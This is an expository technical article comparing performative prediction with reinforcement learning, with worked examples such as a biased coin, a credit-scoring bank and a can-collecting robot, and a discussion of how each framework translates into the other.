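# Is performative prediction reinforcement learning under another name?

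## Background: models that change their data, and agents that learn by acting

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they are later judged on. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn, by trial and reward, how to act in an environment where each action affects what they encounter next. Much of machine learning assumes that the learner cannot influence the source of its data, but these two branches drop that assumption. This similarity raises the question of whether performative prediction is reinforcement learning under another name.

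The standard illustration is a bank that uses credit scores. The bank trains a model on records of past loans and uses it to estimate each applicant's risk of default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, describes how the bank charges an applicant with a bad score a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the score helps bring about the outcome it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), adds that applicants who know about the model may change their payment patterns or other financial features to get a better score, and the correlations in the old records then stop holding. The bank could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by making its predictions conditional on the rate, but applicants' reactions are harder to fix, according to the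 survey.

The bank acts by deploying a scoring rule, people react, and the bank's result depends on their reaction. A reinforcement learning problem has the same outline, and according to the founding paper, each framework can be seen as a case of the other. Judging that claim requires exact definitions of both.

### Performative prediction

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" does something instead of describing something. Economists worried about performative forecasts long before computer scientists did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and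 separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose publishing a forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), where both are numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at some point, where R(ŷ) = ŷ and the published forecast comes true.

Machine learning needs a richer version because a model makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features. Let θ be a model's parameters, z = (x, y) a data point with features x and outcome y, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on that point. In ordinary supervised learning, the data points come from one fixed distribution, and the aim is to find the θ with the lowest expected loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with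 parameters θ. The map doesn't specify how deployment changes the data, so it can cover higher interest rates, applicants who change their finances, or both. In the basic framework, the distribution depends only on the currently deployed model, so the same model brings about the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it. Later versions allow earlier deployments to affect the data.

Write Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ brings about. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on its own data:

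PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Performative prediction has two notions of a good model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it would itself produce. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ, meaning that no other model has lower risk on the data that θ_PS produces when deployed.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank can collect data after deployment, fit the best model to the data, and see whether it beats the model in use. To check optimality, the bank would need to know how applicants would have behaved under every other model, which it generally can't learn from the data from one deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never provide a reason to change it, even if a better model exists.

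Retraining is the usual practical response to shifting data. The bank deploys a model, gathers new data, fits a new model and deploys that one. The formal version, repeated risk minimization, assumes enough data to find the exact minimizer each time:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_t)).

A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure: retraining returns the same model.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

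Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, and Y is 0 otherwise. The loss is the squared difference between Y and the predicted probability. Here μ measures how much X would reveal about Y if forecasts had no effect, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. In the bank's case, X could separate riskier applicants from safer ones, with Y = 1 for default. A larger θ then means that the model predicts a larger gap between the two groups' default rates, which widens the actual gap.

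Suppose that the bank has deployed θ. The true probability that Y = 1 is then 1/2 + qX, where q = μ + εθ. The expected loss of any model θ′ on these data is the variance of Y, which is 1/4 − q², plus the squared error of the forecast, which is (q − θ′)². Adding them gives

Risk(θ′, D(θ)) = 1/4 − 2qθ′ + θ′².

Since q depends only on the model already deployed, the best reply is θ′ = q. Retraining therefore follows the rule θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t, and it comes to rest where θ = μ + εθ, at the stable value μ/(1 − ε). To find the performative risk, set θ′ equal to θ, so that q moves along with the model under evaluation:

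PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The minimum is at μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable and optimal models coincide only if ε = 0, when there is no feedback. Taking μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and starting to retrain from θ = 0, gives these values:

| Deployed θ | Forecast for X = +1 | Actual frequency of Y = 1 for X = +1 | Performative risk | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2500 | 0.2 |
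| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 | 0.248 |
| 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 | 0.2496 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 | 0.267 |

Each forecast in the retraining sequence equals the frequency observed in the previous round, but deploying it changes the frequency slightly. The forecast stops changing at 0.25, where it matches the observed frequency.

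The optimal model is miscalibrated, since it forecasts 0.833 when the actual frequency is 0.767. It still has a lower loss than the stable model because its exaggerated forecast moves the coin's probability further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The variance of Y falls from 0.1875 under the stable model to 0.1789 under the optimal one, while the miscalibration adds only 0.0044 to the loss.

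Someone who deployed θ = 1/3 and then looked at the data would still see room for improvement. On those data, a model with θ = 0.267 has an expected loss of 0.1789, against 0.1833 for the model in use. But deploying the new model shifts the data again and gives a performative risk of 0.1860, so retraining leads away from the optimum here.

### When retraining settles

In the coin example, retraining approaches 0.25 from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining likewise converges to a single point from any start whenever the data do not react too strongly to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. They call the strength of this reaction sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ, the distributions D(θ) and D(φ) are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. This gap is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability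 must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the coin example, the sensitivity is the feedback strength ε.

The loss must meet two requirements. It must be m-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it lies above each of its tangents by at least (m/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. (Many papers write γ for this constant, a letter that reinforcement learning needs for the discount factor.) And it must be β-smooth in the data: moving a data point by some distance changes the gradient of the loss, taken with respect to θ, by at most β times that distance. Write G(θ) for the model that retraining returns after the deployment of θ. The theorem then gives

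‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/m) ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/m is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/m. For the coin, β and m both equal 2, so εβ/m equals ε, which is 0.2. The distance to the stable value in the table does fall to a fifth of its previous size each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

In a short proof, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare G(θ) and G(φ), the models produced by retraining after deploying θ and φ separately. They let v = G(φ) − G(θ), then take the dot product of v with the average gradient of the loss at G(φ), which gives the slope in the direction of v.

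- On the data D(φ), this slope is zero, because G(φ) is the best model for those data. (If G(φ) lies on the boundary of the permitted parameters, the slope is zero or negative, which serves equally well.)
- On the data D(θ), the best model is G(θ), at a distance ‖v‖ from G(φ). Strong convexity makes the slope at least m‖v‖².
- Exchanging one data distribution for the other therefore changes the slope by at least m‖v‖². By smoothness and sensitivity, however, the exchange can change it by at most β‖v‖ · ε‖θ − φ‖.

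Comparing the two bounds and dividing by m‖v‖ gives the inequality. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances by a constant factor has a single fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it.

Perdomo and colleagues show that every assumption matters by giving a counterexample for each one they remove. Let the loss be βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, which is convex but not strongly convex, and let Y always equal εθ. The value θ = 0 is stable, yet retraining from any other point jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. For an example where the data react too strongly to the model, let the loss be (y − θ)² and let Y equal 1 + εθ. With ε = 1 no stable model exists, and with ε above 1 the retrained models diverge unless they start exactly at the stable point. A sudden reaction can also rule out a stable model. If Y is 1 whenever θ is below 1/2 and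 0 otherwise, every model produces data that a different model fits better.

These are worst cases, and particular problems can be easier. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, with applicants who could alter three of ten features to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, and diverged when they reacted strongly. They also tested a variant that uses less computation per round, taking one gradient step after each deployment instead of fully refitting the model. It too converged when reactions were weak, although none of the settings met the condition they had proved sufficient for the variant to converge.

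When retraining converges, the stable model it reaches can be close to optimal. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data point, every stable model lies within 2L_zε/m of every optimal one, so the difference between them matters little when feedback is weak. Even then, finding an optimal model directly can be hard, because the performative risk may be concave under the same conditions that make retraining converge.

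The theorem's weak point is its assumption about how people react. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions necessary in theory but false in many applications. A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above some cutoff creates a jump in outcomes at the cutoff, which no finite sensitivity can describe. Reactions can also be continuous but strong. When εβ/m exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard, a result they credit to Anagnostides and colleagues. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems, such as computing Nash equilibria. Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the learner draw its model at random from a mixture, which changes what stability means.

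### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning begins with an agent that has to act many times. In the general loop that Murphy (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before it chooses again. The most common formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent observes the state of the environment directly. It has these parts:

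- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), the number the agent can expect to receive for action a in state s;
- a distribution ρ over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets the weight of later rewards.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. In the standard setting, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the current state and action, but not on which policy the agent follows or on the earlier history. This independence from history is called the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats it as a requirement on the state more than on the world, meaning that the state has to include everything about the past that matters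 for the future. The same chapter counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, a high battery and a low one. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, if the battery is low, go and recharge. Searching drains the battery, and a search that begins on a low battery may leave the robot stranded, in which case someone has to rescue it, at a reward of −3, and recharge it. The textbook leaves most of the quantities as symbols. Suppose that a successful search yields 3 cans on average and waiting yields 1, with these probabilities:

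| State | Action | Next state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High 0.75, low 0.25 | 3 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low 0.5, high 0.5 (after a rescue) | 0 (an even chance of 3 or −3) |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 0 |

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

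V(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …],

where s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on are the states and actions that occur. Murphy offers a helpful reading of the discount factor: it amounts to assuming that the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.8, the robot can expect to work for five steps. With γ = 0 it would care only about the next reward.

On a low battery, a robot with γ = 0 would wait, since waiting brings 1 can and the other actions bring nothing on average. With γ = 0.8, waiting is a mistake. For a robot that starts with a high battery and always searches while the battery is high, the value depends on what it does when the battery is low. If it always waits, it stays in the low state forever, and its value is 10. If it keeps searching and relies on rescues, its value is 11.25. If it recharges, its value is 12.5, the highest possible. Recharging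 earns no reward itself, but it is worth doing because it returns the robot to a high battery. Such delayed consequences are the main thing an MDP adds to a simple choice among options.

The same values can be computed by counting visits. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent finds itself in each state taking each action, with later visits discounted. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use the plain discounted count, while Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies it by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. In the second form,

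d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over k of γᵏ × the probability that s_k = s and a_k = a,

V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum over all s and a of r(s, a) d(s, a).

The robot that recharges has an occupancy of 5/6 on searching with a high battery and 1/6 on recharging, so its value is 5 × (3 × 5/6 + 0 × 1/6) = 12.5. The robot that waits on a low battery has an occupancy of 1/2 on each of its two pairs, so its value is 5 × (3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 10. Both robots face the same transition probabilities, but their policies differ in how often each row of the table applies, so they would collect different data about the same office.

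Occupancy measures are useful because they turn the search for a good policy into a linear problem. The value is a weighted sum of the entries of d, and a list of nonnegative numbers is a possible occupancy measure exactly when it balances in every state:

the sum over a of d(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ × the sum over all s′ and a of P(s | s′, a) d(s′, a).

In words, the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. Dividing d(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s recovers the policy π(a | s). For a state that the agent never visits, Mandal and colleagues make all actions equally likely.

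An agent that knows the transition probabilities and rewards can calculate the best policy without trying anything. Reinforcement learning methods are for the more common case, in which the agent does not know them and has to learn from the results of its actions. It then has to balance exploring (trying actions whose results are uncertain) against exploiting (repeating actions that have worked well so far).

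The conflict arises even in the bandit problem, which has no changing state. The agent repeatedly chooses among a set of options, sees the reward of the one it chose, and learns nothing directly about the rest. The name comes from slot machines. If the robot's battery never ran low, its task would be a bandit problem with two options, searching and waiting, and it would only have to find out that searching brings more cans. The options can also be continuous, as when the agent chooses a number or a vector. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, but the choice doesn't influence what it sees next. Murphy gives the example of a website that picks an advertisement to suit the page a visitor is reading. In this model, the advertisement affects whether the visitor clicks but not which page comes up next.

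## Translating each framework into the other

Perdomo and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning twice in the founding paper, each time treating a different framework as the more general one. In their review of related work, they say that one can reframe any performative prediction problem as a reinforcement learning or contextual bandit problem. In their closing discussion, they describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction. Each remark is only a few sentences long and leaves the reader to work out most of the translation.

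### A whole model as one action

To turn the bank's problem into an MDP, let the actions be the models that the bank could deploy, so that one action is a complete set of parameters θ. There is a single state s, and every action leads back to it. The reward is minus the performative risk:

r(s, θ) = −PR(θ).

A policy that deploys θ in every round has the value −PR(θ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Since γ is the same for every model, the best policy always deploys a performatively optimal model, whatever the value of γ. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar MDP in which the distribution map serves as the transition function, but they consider the problem closer to a bandit with a continuum of options because earlier deployments have no effect.

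For the coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the reward is −(0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²), a parabola with its peak at θ = 1/3. The reward is still rising at the stable value, θ = 0.25. With γ = 0.8, deploying the optimal model forever gives a discounted return of −0.917, compared with −0.938 for the stable model. A bandit learner would try different values of θ and gradually move towards 1/3.

The reward function therefore determines the optimal model but not the stable one. Stability depends on Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for different pairs of models, while the reward depends only on its values where θ′ = θ. Two problems can have the same reward function but different stable models. Suppose that the forecast doesn't affect a second coin, so that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + 0.2X for every θ, and that the forecaster's loss is the squared error minus 0.4θ², a bonus for bold forecasts. The expected loss of θ is again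 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², so the two coins give the same bandit problem. But the second coin's data never change, so the optimal model is stable and retraining reaches it in one step, whereas with the first coin retraining settles at 0.25.

### Each prediction as an action

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives a finer translation, in which each person's features x are a context, the prediction ŷ is the action, and the loss supplies the reward r(x, ŷ). The paper studies outcome performativity, a special case of performative prediction in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not their features. The features come from a fixed distribution, and the outcome is 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ), which depends only on that person's features and prediction. The paper's example is the early warning systems that US school districts use to find students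 who may not graduate. A prediction can bring a student extra help, and so affect graduation, but it can't change the student's past test scores.

The coin fits this pattern. The forecast for feature X is ŷ = 1/2 + θX, so the actual probability that Y = 1 is

p*(X, ŷ) = 1/2 + μX + ε(ŷ − 1/2).

The parameter θ no longer appears. For X = +1, the expected squared error is 0.6 − ŷ + 0.6ŷ², which is lowest at ŷ = 0.833. For X = −1, the best forecast is 0.167. The optimal model makes these same forecasts, but the learner can now find each one separately instead of searching over whole models.

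The finer translation also lets the learner reuse data. The learner can assign predictions at random, record the triples (x, ŷ, y), and use them to estimate how well any other rule would do without deploying it. Kim and Perdomo prove that, given such data, learning good decision rules reduces to ordinary supervised learning, no matter how the predictions influence the outcomes. A similar reduction works for contextual bandits in general. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents contextual bandits as a transition from bandits to full reinforcement learning, and solves them by predicting the reward of each action. The prediction errors then bound how much reward the learner loses by choosing imperfectly.

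But the translation fails if one person's data depend on predictions about other people. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school has limited resources, so helping one student can mean helping another less. Suppose a school has one tutoring place and gives it to whichever of two students has the higher predicted risk. A student with a predicted risk of 0.6 gets the place if the other student's is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. The same context and action then lead to different chances of graduating, so r(x, ŷ) has no single value. Navigation systems have the same problem, because the travel time on a route depends on the predictions given to other drivers.

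Strategic applicants cause a different failure. They change their features, which are the contexts, so the contexts depend on the policy. A contextual bandit doesn't allow this, and neither does Kim and Perdomo's setting. Treating the whole model as one action covers all of these cases but gives up the convenient function p*.

### A policy as a model

For the opposite translation, Perdomo and colleagues let the data point z be a whole trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The model is the policy. In an ordinary MDP, the probability of a trajectory under policy π is

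ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

These probabilities define D(π), the distribution of trajectories that π produces. Perdomo and colleagues liken retraining to off-policy learning, learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. The agent collects a batch of data with its current policy, finds the best policy for that batch offline, and deploys it.

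Comparing policies on a batch requires a loss, which Perdomo and colleagues do not specify. An obvious candidate is minus the return R(τ), the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory τ. The performative risk of π is then −V(π), so the performatively optimal policies are exactly those with the highest value.

It doesn't work for stability. The risk of a candidate policy π′ on the data from π is

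Risk(π′, D(π)) = the average of −R(τ) over trajectories from π = −V(π).

The candidate policy does not appear on the right-hand side, because the number of cans that a robot collected last week doesn't depend on the policy that someone proposes for next week. Every candidate therefore has the same risk on any given data, so every policy is stable and retraining can return any of them. For example, the policy of waiting whenever the battery is low has a value of 10. On data from that policy, recharging would also score 10, although its true value is 12.5. The convergence theorem for retraining requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not apply to a loss that is constant in the policy.

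Kim and Perdomo mention a similar loss for predictions, 1 − y, which rewards good outcomes and ignores the forecast. Such losses are extreme cases of a distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw. For any deployed model φ, they split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is θ's loss on the current data, and the bracket is the change in loss from moving to the data that θ would produce. A learner can lower the first part by ordinary learning and the second by steering, which means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to do well on. If the loss is minus the return, the first part is the same for every θ, so any improvement has to come from steering.

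### Reweighting the trajectories

A better loss uses the probabilities with which the deployed policy chose its actions. Suppose that the agent logs them, so that they are part of each data point. It can then multiply the return of each trajectory by the weight

w(τ) = π′(a₀ | s₀)/π(a₀ | s₀) × π′(a₁ | s₁)/π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The weight w(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ under π′ divided by its probability under π. The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the agent doesn't need to know them. Averaging w(τ)R(τ) over data from π therefore gives V(π′), the true value of the candidate policy.

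For example, suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a low battery and works for two steps, with discount factor γ = 0.8. It always searches when its battery is high, and waits or recharges with equal probability when its battery is low.

| Actions | Average return | Probability in the data | Weight for "always recharge when low" | Weight for "always wait when low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, then search | 2.4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
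| Wait, then wait | 1.8 | 1/4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait, then recharge | 1.0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, the average return is 1.9 for every candidate policy. With weights, the estimate is 1/2 × 2 × 2.4 = 2.4 for always recharging and 1/4 × 4 × 1.8 = 1.8 for always waiting. Both estimates are correct, even though the robot that collected the data followed neither policy.

If the loss is −w(τ)R(τ), then Risk(π′, D(π)) = −V(π′), whichever policy π produced the data. The same policies π′ therefore minimize the risk on every distribution D(π), so the stable policies are exactly the optimal ones. With unlimited data, retraining finds an optimal policy in one round.

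This result requires the deployed policy to try every action that a candidate policy might take. One way to ensure this is to search only among policies that give each action at least a small probability, say 1%. Researchers call such requirements coverage conditions. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage, in which the data cover every policy under consideration, from single-policy coverage, which is weaker and guarantees only that the algorithm does at least as well as any policy that the data cover well. Mandal and colleagues also need an overlap assumption for finite samples, since the learner observes the environment only through the policy it has deployed.

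Without coverage, reweighting can make a bad policy look stable. Suppose the robot in the example has always waited on a low battery, so that every trajectory in its data has a return of 1.8. Reweighting counts trajectories missing from the data as zero, so a candidate policy that waits with probability p on each step gets an estimated return of 1.8p². The estimate is highest at p = 1, so retraining selects the policy of always waiting, and the data contain no evidence that recharging would bring 2.4. This stability depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the true ranking of policies the same, but the estimate becomes −3.6p², which is highest at p = 0, so retraining selects a policy that never waits.

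Even with coverage, the weights can make the estimates very noisy. If the robot chooses between waiting and recharging with equal probability, a run of ten waits has a probability of 1/1,024, and its weight for the policy of always waiting is 1,024. The estimate then depends on a few trajectories with large weights. Stable and optimal policies coincide in expectation, but a learner with limited data may pick a poor one.

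Another kind of loss treats the problem as supervised learning, an approach that Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) summarize in the title *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. One simple version fits the policy to the logged actions, weighting each action by its reward. If the robot's battery never runs low, searching brings 3 cans and waiting brings 1. Retraining then raises the probability of searching from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The policy improves gradually, but the performative risk is no longer minus the value. The loss for a chosen action is its reward times −log π′(a), which is zero for any policy that always takes the same action, so always waiting and always searching both count as optimal.

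In an ordinary MDP, stable and optimal policies can differ because the loss misrepresents value or because the data lack coverage. With the reweighted loss and full coverage, they can differ only if the environment responds to the policy. In that case, the transition probabilities no longer cancel, and reweighting gives the value that π′ would have in the environment that π produced. Mandal and colleagues use this value to define stability for such environments, but it may differ from the value π′ would have once deployed.

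Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore corresponds to an unusual kind of performative prediction. Its data depend heavily on the deployed policy, but the difference between stability and optimality, which much of the performative prediction literature studies, can disappear.

### From translation to identity

Someone who wanted to use the translations to show that the two fields are the same might argue as follows:

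1. One can write every performative prediction problem as a reinforcement learning problem.
2. One can write every reinforcement learning problem as a performative prediction problem.
3. If two fields can express each other's problems, they study the same thing.
4. Performative prediction and reinforcement learning therefore study the same thing.

The first two premises are true if the aim is to find the optimal model or policy. The third is too broad. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, note that one can turn any supervised learning task into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards, though they see no reason to do so, since it makes the problem harder. By the third premise, even recognizing handwritten letters in a fixed set of labelled images would be reinforcement learning.

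They also argue that there is no general way to convert reinforcement learning back into supervised learning. One reason is that the environment's feedback does not specify the correct action. Another is that the distribution of states depends on the learner's actions, whereas supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution. They illustrate the second problem with a program that learns to steer a car by copying an expert. Even if the program is right 99.99% of the time on the expert's data, one mistake can put the car's wheels off the road, where the program has no examples to follow because the expert never drove there.

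The distribution map removes this second obstacle, which is why performative prediction can represent reinforcement learning when supervised learning can't. The first obstacle remains in the trajectory translation. It made minus the return useless for comparing policies, because the return measures only how good the logged actions were, not how good other actions would have been. In the bank's problem, by contrast, an observed outcome shows how accurate any other forecast would have been on the same data.

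One could also call all of this reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* proposes using the term whenever an algorithm actually receives its objective as numerical rewards, and grants that this is much broader than the usual meaning. Supervised learning is then the special case in which the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour. Under this definition, performative prediction is reinforcement learning and falls outside that special case. But adopting the definition doesn't settle whether a theorem or an algorithm from one field is useful in the other.

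### Retraining loops in practice

Nathan Lambert makes a more substantial case that performative prediction is reinforcement learning in his blog essay *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2021). He argues that when large technology companies retrain their models on people's responses to earlier models, they create the feedback loop at the core of reinforcement learning, whether or not the engineers think of it that way.

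In one of Lambert's examples, a company wants fewer subscribers to cancel. It trains a model on the subscribers most likely to leave, and the model changes the subject lines of the company's emails, perhaps by adding emojis. Some of the most loyal customers find the new emails annoying and leave before the next round of training. He concludes that people who repeatedly train models should study the problems that reinforcement learning researchers already know, such as policies that perform well in one round and fail in the next, or that exploit a reward their designers defined too narrowly.

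In *Clarifying RL*, a later post on Interconnects, Lambert says that the cycle "act, learn, repeat" describes any machine learning system that its owners keep updating. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting deployed systems, similarly groups reinforcement learning and repeated retraining together as data-driven approaches. In its template, designers justify using such an approach instead of alternatives like static models and hand-designed policies.

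Lambert's essay also names two differences. The first is timescale. A company's model may serve huge numbers of users for hours, days or weeks before its replacement is ready, and the longer it stays in use, the more it influences the next training set. The second is distribution shift. Researchers usually train agents in a simulator that stays the same, so old data still describe the system, whereas a company's old data may describe conditions that no longer hold.

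The coin example shows a third difference, in the objective. An agent whose reward is −PR(θ) has no reason to leave θ = 1/3 once it has found it, whereas retraining moves θ away from that value and so lowers the reward. Retraining still involves a cycle of acting and learning, so Lambert's practical advice still applies, but a system can go through that cycle without maximizing the reward that the translation assigns to it.

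### What a translation has to preserve

Perdomo and colleagues object that the framework in their own first translation is so broad that it loses many of the details that make performativity interesting and tractable to analyze. Suppose that the bias in the coin example is known to respond linearly to the forecast, and that a learner has deployed θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 and observed q = 0.20 and q = 0.24. Then q must equal 0.2 + 0.2θ, and the learner can calculate the optimal model, 1/3, without deploying anything else. In a bandit problem with an arbitrary reward function, the learner would have only the rewards of the two deployed models, −0.25 and −0.194, which give no information about other models.

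The advantage comes partly from seeing the data instead of only the score, and partly from assuming a linear response, which is not part of the definition of performative prediction. Kim and Perdomo point out that if the data can respond in any way, finding an optimal model takes an exhaustive search. The general problem is then as hard as the bandit problem, and the performative formulation helps by making it natural to state assumptions about D(θ).

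Kim and Perdomo also object that an abstract reward r(x, ŷ) hides how different goals are related, and this objection applies even where treating each prediction as an action works. For the coin with X = +1, a forecaster who wants accuracy should predict 0.833. One who wants Y to be 1 as often as possible should predict 1, which raises the actual probability to 0.8. Both answers follow from the same function p*, so a learner that has estimated p* can switch from one goal to the other without new data. If the problem is stated only in terms of rewards, the two goals become separate problems.

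Theoretical computer science has a stricter notion of translation that accounts for the resources an algorithm uses. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) defines a reduction from reinforcement learning to regression, which is predicting a numerical quantity from examples. The definition limits how often the algorithm may call a regression routine and how much error it may make, and a computational version also limits its running time. By an analogous standard, turning performative prediction into a bandit problem would count as a good reduction only if bandit algorithms then solved it with a reasonable number of deployments. Setting the reward to −PR(θ) doesn't guarantee this.

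A translation should also preserve the kind of solution sought. Barto and Dietterich distinguish properties that a learner can recognize by examining one candidate from properties that require comparing it with others. Being the better of two options requires comparison, so a learner has to examine the worse option too, and they trace the conflict between exploring and exploiting to this fact. Performative optimality also requires comparison, whereas the bank can recognize a stable model from the data collected after deploying it. The search for an optimal model therefore has the central difficulty of reinforcement learning, while the bank can search for a stable one by repeating ordinary supervised learning after each deployment.

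## What the learner sees after each deployment

After deploying a model θ, the learner sees samples from the resulting distribution D(θ). *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls these samples performative feedback, and argues that they distinguish performative prediction from a bandit problem in which each model is one action and the learner sees only the score of each model it deploys.

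Since the learner knows the loss function, it can use the samples to score models that it has never deployed. A bank that has used one scoring rule for a month can calculate how accurate another rule would have been on that month's applicants. The only missing information is how the applicants and their outcomes would have shifted under the other rule.

Suppose the bank in the coin example has deployed the stable model, θ = 0.25. On the resulting data, the untried model θ = 1/3 has an expected loss of 1/4 − 2 × 0.25 × 1/3 + 1/9 = 0.1944, but its true performative risk is 0.1833. The estimate is 0.0111 too high because deploying θ = 1/3 would make outcomes easier to predict.

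If forecasts had no effect on the coin, the estimate would be exact for every model, and one deployment with enough data would identify the best model, but a bandit learner would still have to try many values of θ.

### Bounding the unknown shift

For an untried model θ′, the error in such an estimate is the difference between its loss on D(θ′) and its loss on D(θ). By the definition of sensitivity, the two distributions are at most ε‖θ′ − θ‖ apart, so turning one into the other means moving probability by at most that distance on average. Let L_z be the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between data points. The average loss then changes by at most L_z times the average distance moved:

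|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ L_z ε‖θ′ − θ‖.

A bandit learner has to start from the score PR(θ) instead. Moving from PR(θ) to PR(θ′) changes the model as well as the data, so the bound also needs L_θ, the most that the loss can change per unit change in the parameters:

|PR(θ′) − PR(θ)| ≤ (L_θ + L_z ε)‖θ′ − θ‖.

For the coin, let θ range from −1/2 to 1/2, which keeps the forecasts between 0 and 1. Then L_z = 1 and L_θ = 2. With ε = 0.2, one deployment of θ = 0.25 gives these results:

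| What the learner sees | Estimate for θ = 1/3 | Margin of error | Possible risk of θ = 1/3 | Models it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 0.1875 | 2.2 × 1/12 = 0.183 | 0.004 to 0.371 | None |
| Samples | 0.1944 | 0.2 × 1/12 = 0.017 | 0.178 to 0.211 | All below 0.05 or above 0.45 |

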